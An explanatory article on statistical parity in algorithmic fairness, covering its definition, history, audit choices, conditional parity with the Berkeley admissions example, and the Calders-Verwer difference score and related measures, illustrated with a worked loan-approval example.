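# Statistical parity and its two approximate measures, the Calders-Verwer score and the p%-rule

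## What statistical parity requires

Under statistical parity, a decision procedure treats social groups equally if each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. For example, a bank that approves 40% of the men who apply for a loan must also approve 40% of the women who apply. Psychologists studying educational and employment tests described a version of the idea in 1971. Computer scientists arrived at it again around 2009, and many of them call it demographic parity.

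The decisions in question are mostly yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or invite a candidate to interview. Organisations often leave these decisions, or the initial screening, to a classifier, a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns a yes or a no. Developers usually build a classifier from records of past cases in which the outcome, called the label, is already known. A learning program searches these records for patterns that connect the facts to the label. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as an estimated probability that the applicant will repay, and then approve everyone who scores above a threshold.

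Some labels deserve more trust than others. Whether a borrower repaid is a recorded fact, but in hiring the label is often just an earlier employer's decision. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an employment bureau that marks a match as successful whenever a company hires the applicant. If companies have systematically favoured white men for senior posts, a model trained on the bureau's records will reproduce that preference in its predictions.

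The positive decision is the outcome that the person wants, such as approval or release. However, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the textbook chapter *Classification* that work on loan default commonly calls the unwanted outcome "positive", which often causes confusion.

### A lender with 900 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 900 applications, 600 from group A and 300 from group B. Group B is the protected group because it may be at a disadvantage, and group A is the comparison group. The 900 applicants form the pool, the set of people over whom the rates are calculated. In each group, the lender's model approves 70% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

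| | Group A (comparison) | Group B (protected) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Would repay | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Base rate | 50% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Approved, would repay | 210 | 70 | 280 |
| Approved, would not repay | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| All approved | 240 | 90 | 330 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% | 36.7% |

The base rate is the share of a group with the positive label, here the share who would repay. It describes the applicants, or at least the records about them. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision, so it describes what the lender did. A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. The example stipulates how the refused applicants would have behaved.

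### Equal rates and independence

Write D = 1 for the positive decision and D = 0 for a refusal, and write G = 1 for the protected group and G = 0 for the comparison group. Statistical parity is then the condition

P(D = 1 | G = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = 0),

where the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the protected group's selection rate and the right side is the comparison group's. The lender's rates are 30% and 40%, so its decisions fail the test.

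Any common approval rate satisfies the condition. The lender could approve 40% of each group, or 30%, or nobody. To keep the total at 330 approvals, it would have to approve 220 applicants from group A and 110 from group B, which is 36.7% of each.

Equal selection rates amount to statistical independence between the decision and group membership. To see why, let q₁ and q₀ be the selection rates of the protected and comparison groups, and let π be the protected group's share of the pool. The selection rate of the whole pool is a weighted average:

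P(D = 1) = πq₁ + (1 − π)q₀.

If the two groups' approval rates, q₁ and q₀, both equal q, the approval rate for the whole pool is also q, because it is an average of the two. The refusal rate is then 1 − q in each group and in the whole pool. The decision is therefore independent of group, meaning that knowing a person's group does not change the probability of approval or refusal. Conversely, if the decision is independent of group, both groups must have the overall approval rate, so q₁ = q₀.

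Independence is symmetrical. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) points out that, under parity, knowing a person's outcome therefore gives no information about their group. The lender's decisions do give some information about an applicant's group. An applicant picked at random has a 33.3% chance of belonging to group B, but the chance is 27.3% (90 of 330) among approved applicants and 36.8% (210 of 570) among refused applicants.

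A stronger requirement is that the score itself be independent of group membership. *Classification* notes that any single threshold applied to everyone will then produce equal selection rates. Equal rates at one threshold do not guarantee equal rates at another, so the rates may become unequal if a lender later raises its threshold.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) lists "equal acceptance rate", "group fairness" and "benchmarking" as other names for statistical parity. Some computer scientists also call it "disparate impact", which is unfortunate because in US law that term covers any neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group and must then be justified.

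### The same requirement as a matching of shares

People often put the demand in terms of representation: if a third of the applicants belong to group B, a third of the successful applicants should too. This sounds like a different requirement, but Bargh and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to equal selection rates. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of people in the protected and comparison groups. The protected group then has q₁N₁ successful members out of q₁N₁ + q₀N₀ in total, and matching shares require

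q₁N₁ / (q₁N₁ + q₀N₀) = N₁ / (N₁ + N₀).

Dividing both sides by N₁ and multiplying out gives

q₁(N₁ + N₀) = q₁N₁ + q₀N₀.

Cancelling q₁N₁ from both sides leaves q₁N₀ = q₀N₀, so q₁ = q₀. Conversely, if both rates equal q, the left side of the first equation becomes qN₁ / [q(N₁ + N₀)], and q cancels to leave N₁ / (N₁ + N₀). The proof assumes only that both groups have members and that someone receives the positive decision.

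In the loan example, group B makes up 33.3% of the pool but only 27.3% of the approved applicants. If it received 110 of the 330 approvals, its share would be exactly one third and the two groups' approval rates would be equal.

The equivalence is useful because public bodies often compare shares. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, cite an investigation of checks on whether students were eligible for their government grants. They also cite the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose assessment framework calls for a comparison with population shares when an organisation uses profiling to pick people for closer investigation. The outcome in these cases is unwanted, but this does not affect exact parity, since two groups investigated at equal rates also avoid investigation at equal rates. Both shares must refer to the same pool, so the proof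 does not cover a comparison between a group's share of approved loans and its share of a city's residents.

### What the criterion leaves out

The definition of statistical parity does not involve repayment. An auditor can check for parity knowing only each person's group and the decision they received. For the lender, four counts are enough: 240 approvals and 360 refusals in group A, and 90 approvals and 210 refusals in group B.

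Very different classifiers can satisfy statistical parity, as a hypothetical mortgage lender in the paper by Bargh and colleagues shows. The lender receives 6,000 applications from experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, of whom 200 would. Two versions of its classifier each pass 1,800 experienced and 600 young applicants to the next stage, which is 30% of each group. In both groups, the first version selects only 30% of the people who would repay, while the second selects 70%. This difference matters to the applicants and the bank, but a test of statistical parity does not detect it.

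Statistical parity does not use labels, and whether this is a strength or a weakness depends largely on how reliable the labels are. Bargh and colleagues consider it a practical advantage, because reliable labels are scarce, and it helps explain why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted the criterion. An auditor may be glad to do without labels that come from past hiring decisions of doubtful fairness. But if the labels are sound, leaving them out discards the most direct evidence of whether the right people were approved.

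Equalized odds is the best-known criterion that does use labels. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as independence between the decision and group membership among people with the same label. For yes-or-no decisions, the groups must have equal true positive rates (the share approved among people with the positive label) and equal false positive rates (the share approved among people with the negative label).

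The lender's model satisfies equalized odds exactly, with rates of 70% and 10% in both groups, but it violates statistical parity because the groups' base rates differ.

### Where the criterion came from

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted a decade of research into whether educational and employment tests were fair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this history. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington expressed four rival criteria as conditions on the correlation between a person's group and test score. One of them, which Darlington called "starkly simple" and did not discuss at length, set that correlation to zero. Hutchinson and Mitchell recognise it as today's demographic parity, although for scores zero correlation is somewhat weaker than independence, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For two groups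 and a yes-or-no decision, zero correlation is the same as equal selection rates. The counterpart of equalized odds followed in 1976, after which research on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped.

In computer science, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini's *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008) studied rules that programs extract from databases and that organisations might then apply to credit or benefit claims. It showed that deleting the discriminatory attributes from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. In redlining, for example, a rule based on neighbourhood can discriminate by race. Since changing the inputs does not guarantee fair results, it is natural to place a condition on the outputs.

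In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy sought an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. This independence is statistical parity, though the paper does not call it that. Kamiran and Calders pursued a similar aim the same year in *Classifying without discriminating*, which presents a method for learning an unbiased model from biased training data. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), Hort, Chen and colleagues found between three and seven papers a year on bias mitigation methods from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018.

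Dwork and colleagues gave the criterion a general definition under the name "statistical parity", in a paper that mainly recommends something else. Their own proposal is that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly, and they regard parity between groups as sometimes desirable but inadequate by itself. Their definition nevertheless includes a feature that any practical use of the criterion requires, namely an allowance for error. Two groups satisfy parity "up to bias ε" if their distributions over outcomes lie no further apart than ε, where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. With only two outcomes, approval and refusal, this comes to

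½(|q₁ − q₀| + |(1 − q₁) − (1 − q₀)|) = |q₁ − q₀|,

so the condition says that the selection rates may differ by at most ε.

### Why exact equality is too much to ask

The definition of parity concerns probabilities, but an auditor sees only a finite number of decisions. Kamiran and Calders therefore distinguish the true proportions of men and women who would be hired from the proportions in the data. In their example of ten job applicants, four of five men and two of five women succeed. With groups this small, a single decision changes a group's selection rate by 20 percentage points, so one or two cases can easily produce a large gap.

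Larger groups reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose each of the lender's 900 applicants had the same 40% chance of approval, independently of the others, so that parity held perfectly in the probabilities. The two observed selection rates would still be equal in only about one batch of applications in fifty. Some group sizes also make equal rates impossible unless the lender approves everyone or no one. This would happen if group A had 601 applicants instead of 600, because 601 and 300 have no common divisor greater than one.

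Hardt and colleagues set aside sampling error by assuming that the probabilities are known, arguing that reasonably balanced data allow very accurate estimates. This simplification is sensible in a theoretical paper, but harder to accept when judging a lender on 300 applications from the protected group, because the selection rates will almost always differ somewhat. In practice, the task is to measure the gap, either as the difference between the two selection rates, called the Calders-Verwer (CV) score, or as their ratio, for which the p%-rule sets a minimum.

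## Deciding what to count: the decision, the groups and the pool

Before calculating selection rates, an auditor has to settle what counts as the positive decision, which groups to compare and who belongs in the pool. These choices can change the size of the gap between groups and even its direction.

### The decision and the cut-off

Many selection processes have several stages. An employer may screen applications with a model, interview some of the people who pass and make offers to a few, so "selected" could mean reaching the interview or getting the job. If a model produces scores, the result also depends on the cut-off. Suppose the lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 60. The table shows one set of scores that would give the approval rates of 40% and 30%.

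| Cut-off | Group A at or above it | Group B at or above it | Group A rate | Group B rate | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 15 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 60 | 240 | 90 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 40 | 360 | 180 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 20 | 480 | 270 | 80% | 90% | −10 points |

The scores are the same in every row. Group A's scores are spread evenly across the scale, while group B's are clustered in the middle, so lowering the cut-off first closes the gap and then reverses it. A lender that only wanted to pass a parity test could choose a cut-off of 40, even though group A has 120 of the 135 highest scores.

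Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, warn that equal pass rates at an early screening can hide unequal rankings that influence later decisions. For example, the lender might first screen out applicants who score below 40, and a loan officer might then approve everyone who scores at least 60. The screening passes 60% of each group, so an audit of that stage alone would find parity. The officer then approves 240 of the 360 applicants left in group A (67%) but only 90 of the 180 left in group B (50%), which brings the final rates back to 40% and 30%. It is worth measuring both the whole process and each stage, because applicants care about the final outcome and the stage figures show where the gap arises.

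Some users of scores have no fixed cut-off. Raghavan and Kim note that an employer may work down a ranked list, interviewing people until it makes an offer, or a human evaluator may treat the score as one factor among many. Selection rates at an assumed cut-off then do not reflect how the employer uses the model. One alternative, described in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015), compares the whole rankings by pairing every member of one group with every member of the other and counting how often the first has the higher score. In the lender's case, if scores in the same 20-point band count as ties worth half a win, group A wins 53% of the pairs. This is close to an even 50%, yet group A's applicants are four times as likely to score 80 or more. A highly selective employer should therefore compare rates at the top of the list.

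The choice of cut-off matters unless the score is independent of group, the stronger requirement described in the previous section. Parity tests are even less suited to software that extracts skills from a CV or writes a description of a candidate, because there is no selection to count until someone acts on the output.

### Comparing more than two groups

Researchers usually take the protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, from the law. If there are more than two groups, they must also decide what to compare each one with. Žliobaitė lists three options: comparing every pair of groups, comparing each group with everyone else, or comparing each group with a single reference group. For k groups, these take k(k − 1)/2, k and k − 1 comparisons respectively.

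Suppose the lender's group A consists of two ethnic groups. The lender approves 176 of the 400 applicants in group A1 (44%) and 64 of the 200 in group A2 (32%). Group B, at 30%, is still 10 points behind everyone else combined, but it is 14 points behind A1, the most favoured group. Group A2 is 12 points behind A1, which the original table did not show because it combined the two groups.

Some auditors compare a group with the whole pool, including the group itself. This makes the gap look smaller. In the notation of the previous section, where π is the protected group's share of the pool, the overall selection rate is πq₁ + (1 − π)q₀, so

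overall rate − q₁ = (1 − π)(q₀ − q₁).

Group B makes up a third of the pool, so two thirds of its 10-point gap remains, or 6.7 points. For a group that made up 90% of the pool, a tenth would remain.

An auditor who makes several comparisons has more than one gap to report. Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest, based on conversations with legal experts, and mentions an average weighted by group size as an alternative. An average can hide the poor treatment of a small group. The largest gap will reveal it, but that gap is also more likely to be due to chance, because rates in small groups vary a lot.

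### Combinations of characteristics

A classifier can satisfy parity for race and for sex and still violate it for the two combined. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by race and by sex, with the two independent of each other. A classifier gives the positive decision only to black men and white women. It selects half of each race and half of each sex, so separate checks on race and sex would show perfect parity, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

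This example is extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews later experiments in which common remedies, such as reweighting the training data or adjusting a model's outputs, often satisfied a fairness requirement for single characteristics but left substantial violations for combinations of them.

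The lender can check the combinations too, but their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, more than the lender has applicants. The lender also can't be required to achieve parity for every conceivable group, because an auditor who has seen the decisions can always construct a group that did badly. For instance, the lender's 570 refused applicants are a group with a selection rate of zero.

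Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that fairly simple rules can define from protected characteristics. They also weight each group's gap by its size. For every such group g, they require

P(g) × |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g)| ≤ γ,

where P(g) is the group's share of the pool and γ is the tolerance. Black women in the example make up a quarter of the population and have a selection rate of 0 against an overall rate of 50%, so the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The weighting prevents tiny groups with unreliable rates from dominating the result, but it offers them little protection. If the lender refused every member of a group that made up 1% of its pool, the left side would be only 0.004, compared with 0.022 for group B.

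Kearns and colleagues prove that, even with these restrictions, checking all the groups is as hard as a well-known problem in learning theory that researchers do not expect any fast method to solve in every case. The proof also suggests a practical approach, in which an auditor trains an ordinary learning program to predict the decisions from protected characteristics alone. If the program finds a rule that predicts them better than chance, that rule defines a group with a gap.

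### When nobody has recorded the groups

All these comparisons require the auditor to know who belongs to each group. Organisations often lack this information, sometimes because the law prevents them from collecting it. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask about race in applications for consumer credit other than mortgages.

Žliobaitė argues that a learning program needs historical data that includes group membership to control the gap between groups, and that a model built without it can avoid discrimination only by luck. Žliobaitė would let developers use this information to build the model, as long as the finished model does not use it to make decisions.

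One solution is to ask applicants to state their group voluntarily and keep the answers from the people making the decisions. This works well if most people answer, but those who decline may have had different outcomes from those who respond. Another solution is to estimate group membership from information such as surnames and addresses, although errors in the estimates will affect the measured gap.

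Suppose an estimate places 90% of the lender's group A and 80% of its group B correctly, and the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions within each group. The estimate assigns 300 people to group B, of whom 240 are actual members and 60 belong to group A. About 72 of the 240 and 24 of the 60 were approved, a combined rate of 32%. The same calculation gives 39% for the 600 people assigned to group A. The measured gap is 7 percentage points, while the true gap is 10.

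Errors of this kind make a gap look smaller, but others can exaggerate it. If the estimate relies on addresses and the lender's model also penalises certain neighbourhoods, the model will refuse a disproportionate share of the people assigned to group B. An auditor should therefore test the estimate on a sample of people whose group is known and check whether its errors differ between approved and refused applicants.

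### The pool

The lender's pool has so far been its 900 applicants. Suppose it now advertises in neighbourhoods where many members of group B live, and attracts 100 more applicants from that group and approves 10 of them. Its approval rate for group B falls to 25% (100 of 400), and the gap grows from 10 to 15 percentage points, although 10 more members of group B have loans and nobody has lost one. Suppose instead that staff discourage 100 of the original 300 group B applicants from applying, all of whom the model would have refused. The rate for group B rises to 45% (90 of 200), which is 5 points higher than group A's.

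The US employment guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, allow for both problems. Raghavan and Kim explain that, under the guidelines, an employer that makes special efforts to recruit women or minorities should not necessarily be judged on selection rates alone, and that if an employer has discouraged them from applying, the rates may not show the full effect of its practices. An auditor can't tell from application records how many people the lender discouraged. To find out, the auditor would need to compare the applicants with the people who might have applied, a group that is much harder to define.

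An auditor may also prefer a narrower pool, such as qualified applicants. If "qualified" means people who would repay, the lender passes, because it approves 70% of them in each group. But this compares true positive rates, which is part of equalized odds, and a real lender does not know which of the refused applicants would have repaid. A more practical definition might be everyone who meets a minimum income. The test would then not detect whether the income requirement itself excludes a larger share of group B.

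The pool is especially hard to choose when nobody applies. Raghavan and Kim consider an algorithm that searches the profiles on a recruitment platform and recommends the ten best matches for a job. The pool could be everyone on the platform, people in the same industry or people with suitable qualifications. Suppose the algorithm recommends seven men and three women, and women make up 50% of the platform, 30% of the industry and 20% of the qualified candidates. Women are then under-represented if the pool is the platform, exactly represented if it is the industry and over-represented if it is the qualified candidates.

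Any finding of parity therefore applies only to a particular pool. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later, and a developer who chooses the test data can choose a pool that makes the model look better.

### Comparing like with like

Restricting the pool to qualified people is one way to compare people in similar positions. Conditional parity generalises the idea by requiring equal selection rates among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as the job they applied for. If E is the characteristic, the requirement is

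P(D = 1 | G = 1, E = e) = P(D = 1 | G = 0, E = e)

for every value e that E can take.

Suppose 400 of the lender's applicants in group A have high incomes and 200 have low incomes, while in group B 100 have high incomes and 200 have low incomes. The lender approves half of the high-income applicants and a fifth of the low-income applicants, regardless of group. It approves 200 + 40 = 240 people in group A and 50 + 40 = 90 in group B, as in the original example. The lender violates statistical parity by 10 percentage points but satisfies conditional parity given income.

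The best-known real example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) reports that 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and that the university accepted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. With so many applicants, the gap was extremely unlikely to be due to chance. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments, which together had a wider gap.

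| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and men led by only three or four percentage points in the other two. The overall gap arose because men and women applied to different departments. Just over half of the men applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7% of the women. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

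For a fairer overall comparison, Freedman and colleagues average the departmental rates, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. With the same weights for both sexes, the average is 39% for men and 43% for women, so any bias in these departments appears to have favoured women. Almost all of the difference comes from department A. Without it, the average is about 33% for both sexes.

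### Explained and unexplained difference

A legitimate factor may explain only part of a gap. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, propose a way to separate that part from the rest. They imagine a university with two programmes and 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. One programme, medicine, is harder to enter and attracts more women, and both programmes favour men.

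| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Admission rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Admitted | 120 | 50 | 70 | 360 |

Overall, the university admits 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a gap of 22 points. To find out how much of this is due to the choice of programme, Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate what each programme's admission rate would be if it treated men and women equally. They take the average of the male and female rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. If r(e) is this estimated rate for programme e, the explained difference is

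Σₑ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × r(e),

where P(e | men) is the share of men who apply to programme e and the sum runs over all programmes. The calculation is (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 0.12. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points of the gap. The remaining 10 points are unexplained, and Žliobaitė and colleagues call them "bad" discrimination.

The estimated rates strongly affect the result. Using each programme's actual admission rate instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject the actual rates because the bias against women has lowered the rate for medicine, where most applicants are women. Using them would treat part of the bias as evidence that medicine is more selective. Their own choice relies on the assumption that, within each programme,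 the share of men the bias helps is about the same as the share of women it harms, which may not be true elsewhere.

When r(e) is the simple average, the formula for the unexplained part reduces to

Σₑ ½[P(e | men) + P(e | women)] × (men's rate in e − women's rate in e).

The unexplained part is a weighted average of the gaps within the programmes. Both gaps are 10 points in this example, so the unexplained part is also 10 points. For Berkeley's six largest departments, the formula gives about −3.5 points, a small advantage for women. Since the overall gap was about 14 points in men's favour, the choice of department explains nearly 18 points, more than the entire gap.

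The method can handle several explanatory factors if an auditor first sorts people into sets with similar characteristics. In her survey, Žliobaitė describes doing this with a clustering program.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues recommend a similar measure, conditional demographic disparity, as standard statistical evidence in European discrimination cases. It compares shares instead of rates. Among people with a given set of characteristics, there is a disparity if the protected group makes up a larger share of those who do not receive the positive decision than of those who do.

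Across all applicants, the lender shows a disparity, since group B makes up 36.8% of those refused and 27.3% of those approved. But group B makes up 20% of both among high-income applicants and 50% of both among low-income applicants. The disparity disappears once income is taken into account because the groups have equal approval rates within each income band, which is equivalent to having equal shares of the approved and the refused.

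Comparing the two shares is better for minorities than asking, as some European courts have, whether the protected group makes up most of the people at a disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 black employees. A rule that harmed all ten black employees would pass the majority test as long as it also harmed at least ten white ones.

To summarise the results across departments or income bands, Wachter and colleagues average the shares, weighting by number of applicants. In Berkeley's six largest departments, women were 32% of the people admitted and 46% of those rejected. After adjusting for department, they put the figures at 42% and 40%. Their table appears to omit 40 men whom department B admitted, but correcting this changes the figures only to 41% and 39%.

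They advise against searching every combination of characteristics for a disparity, because even an unbiased system will show some by chance. They would examine a single combination only if they had a convincing reason to suspect it beforehand, and would otherwise use the overall summary. They also say the measure describes the size of a disparity, and they leave judges to decide whether the disparity is unlawful.

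### Which factors are legitimate?

All of these methods require someone to decide which factors can justify a difference. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that there is no objective answer and leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field. In the widely used set of US income records they analyse, a variable called "relationship" accounts for much of the income gap between men and women, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so it largely records a person's sex. They consider weekly working hours a perfectly valid explanation, though one might object that women often work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid care.

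The choice can change whether a model counts as discriminatory. Žliobaitė and colleagues used an existing method to equalise the overall rates for men and women in these records. The result satisfied statistical parity, but it discriminated against men if marital status counted as a legitimate factor.

A stricter approach rejects any explanation correlated with the protected characteristic. Žliobaitė's survey describes a measure by Koray Mancuhan and Chris Clifton that has this effect. If women were more likely to apply to medicine, the measure would count any difference between the admission rates for medicine and computer science as discriminatory. Žliobaitė considers this a limitation, and the measure does seem too strict when one programme just has more applicants per place. But accepting correlated factors is also risky, because Žliobaitė and colleagues have to assume that the historical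 data contain no redlining.

The calculations cannot settle the matter. Suppose the lender's two income bands were two postcodes, with the same numbers of applicants and approvals. Postcode would explain the entire 10-point gap, just as income did, even if the lender had marked down one postcode because of who lived there. Income is more obviously connected with repayment, but it may also reflect discrimination, for instance if employers have underpaid members of group B.

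Adjusting for income makes sense if the auditor wants to know whether the lender treats similar borrowers alike, provided that income predicts repayment. But if the auditor wants to know whether the two groups have equal access to credit, the adjustment removes part of what they are trying to measure. Similarly, comparing applicants within departments is a good way to judge Berkeley's admissions decisions, but it cannot show whether the university should have offered more places in the subjects that women chose.

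The choice of factors also needs a limit, because a sufficiently detailed factor can explain any gap. If an auditor compares only applicants with identical scores, any lender with a single cut-off will satisfy conditional parity, however biased the scores are. Wachter and colleagues argue that courts should decide which factors are reasonable in each case, since developers who build their own choices into a system lack democratic legitimacy. Until a court or regulator has decided, an auditor can report the gap with and without each disputed factor to show how much the result depends on it.

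## The difference measure: the Calders-Verwer score

The Calders-Verwer (CV) score is the comparison group's selection rate minus the protected group's:

d = P(D = 1 | G = 0) − P(D = 1 | G = 1) = q₀ − q₁.

For the lender, d = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Group B has 300 applicants, so at group A's approval rate it would have received 30 more loans.

The score is zero when the selection rates are equal, positive when the comparison group's rate is higher, and negative when the protected group's rate is higher. It is 1 if the lender approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, and −1 in the opposite case. Counting refusals instead of approvals changes the sign but not the size, since (1 − q₀) − (1 − q₁) = −(q₀ − q₁).

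Dwork and colleagues' definition allows for error, which in terms of the score means |d| ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance. The absolute value makes the test apply to both groups. At the cut-off of 20 in the earlier table, for example, d = −0.10, which would pass a rule that d must not exceed 0.05 but fail the same rule for |d|. The auditor should still report the sign, because it shows which group is at a disadvantage.

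If approvals count as 1 and refusals as 0, each group's selection rate is its average decision. Žliobaitė's survey therefore calls the score the "mean difference" and notes that it also works for numerical outcomes. If the lender set interest rates, for instance, an auditor could compare the two groups' average rates.

### Origin and name

The score is named after Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, who used it in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010). A naive Bayes classifier estimates how strongly each recorded fact indicates the positive label, then combines the estimates as if the facts were unrelated among people with the same label. Calders and Verwer wanted to make the classifier's decisions independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender. They were concerned with labels that came from biased decisions, and warned that companies applying ordinary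 machine learning to such data could face huge fines under discrimination law. They proposed three ways to train the classifier and used the difference in selection rates, which they called the discrimination score, to measure how far its decisions were from independence. The paper later won a Test of Time Award, according to TU Delft's announcement, *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).

Calders and Verwer were not the first to subtract one rate from the other. Žliobaitė calls this difference the most popular measure in early work on the subject and lists two papers from 2009 that used it, one of them under the name "slift_d". The name "CV score" appears in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012).

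Because the score compares only two rates, Kamishima and colleagues also proposed an index that works for any number of groups. It is the mutual information between the decision y and the group s:

Σ P(y, s) × ln[P(y, s) / (P(y)P(s))],

where the sum runs over every combination of decision and group. Each term compares the actual share of people in a combination with the share expected if decision and group were independent, so the index is zero under statistical parity. To put it on a scale from 0 to 1, they divide it by √(H(Y)H(S)), where the entropies H(Y) and H(S) measure how uncertain the decision and the group are.

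For the lender, the index is 0.0049 before this division and 0.0075 after it. Few people would guess from a score of 0.0075, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the gap is 10 percentage points. Žliobaitė advises against using mutual information to quantify discrimination, partly because it does not rise in proportion to the discrimination and partly because it does not show which group is worse off.

### Measuring the data and the model

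An auditor can calculate the score for the labels in a set of records or for the decisions of a model, and Kamiran and Calders define it separately for each. In the lender's case, the labels record who would repay, so their score is the gap between the base rates, 0.50 − 0.333 = 0.167. The score for the decisions is 0.10, so the model's decisions differ less between the groups than repayment does. The lender approves 70% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, so a group with base rate b has a selection rate of

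0.7b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.6b.

The gap in decisions is therefore 0.6 times the gap in base rates.

Researchers often test their methods on the Adult dataset, the US income records mentioned in the previous section, where the positive label is an income above $50,000 a year. The version that Kamiran and Calders used has 32,650 men and 16,192 women. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women have the positive label, and the score for the labels is 0.1945.

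A model trained on these records can widen the gap. According to Kamishima and colleagues, Calders and Verwer found that an ordinary naive Bayes classifier raised the score from 0.19 to about 0.34, and to 0.28 even when they removed gender from the training data. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to how learning programs generalise. They tend to ignore rare patterns, and women with high incomes were rare in the data.

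Other models narrow the gap. A decision tree, which classifies people through a series of questions about their characteristics, scored 0.165 when Kamiran and Calders trained it on the Adult data and 0.167 when they left out sex. Leaving out sex made a much larger difference with Dutch census records from 2001, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious occupation. The score fell from 0.349 to 0.179, which is still a substantial gap.

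### Covariance and area under the curve

The CV score is closely related to several familiar statistics. One is covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. Let C = 1 for members of the comparison group and 0 for members of the protected group, whose share of the pool is π. The covariance of the decision and C is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

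cov(D, C) = (1 − π)q₀ − (1 − π)[πq₁ + (1 − π)q₀] = π(1 − π)(q₀ − q₁).

The covariance is therefore d multiplied by the two groups' shares of the pool. For the lender it is 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.022. The size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues gave the same figure for group B in the previous section, because that measure is the absolute value of the covariance.

Multiplying the covariance by the number of applicants gives 900 × 0.022 ≈ 20, the number of swaps the lender would have to make to achieve parity. Kamiran and Calders derive this formula for correcting training labels, but it also applies to decisions. In each swap, the lender refuses one applicant it had approved in group A and approves one it had refused in group B. This reduces the gap by 1/600 + 1/300 = 1/200, so closing a gap of 0.10 takes 20 swaps.

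Dividing the covariance by the variance of C, which is π(1 − π), gives d again. This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the decision from group membership, so the CV score is the coefficient on group in an ordinary regression with group as its only input. Covariance can also extend beyond two groups. FairCOCCO, which van der Schaar (2022) helped develop, uses a more general form of covariance to handle several protected characteristics at once, including continuous ones such as age.

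The score is also related to the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the share of pairs that the comparison group wins in the pairwise comparison described in the previous section, with ties counting as half. If each person's result is just approval or refusal, then

AUC = q₀(1 − q₁) + ½[q₀q₁ + (1 − q₀)(1 − q₁)] = 0.5 + 0.5d.

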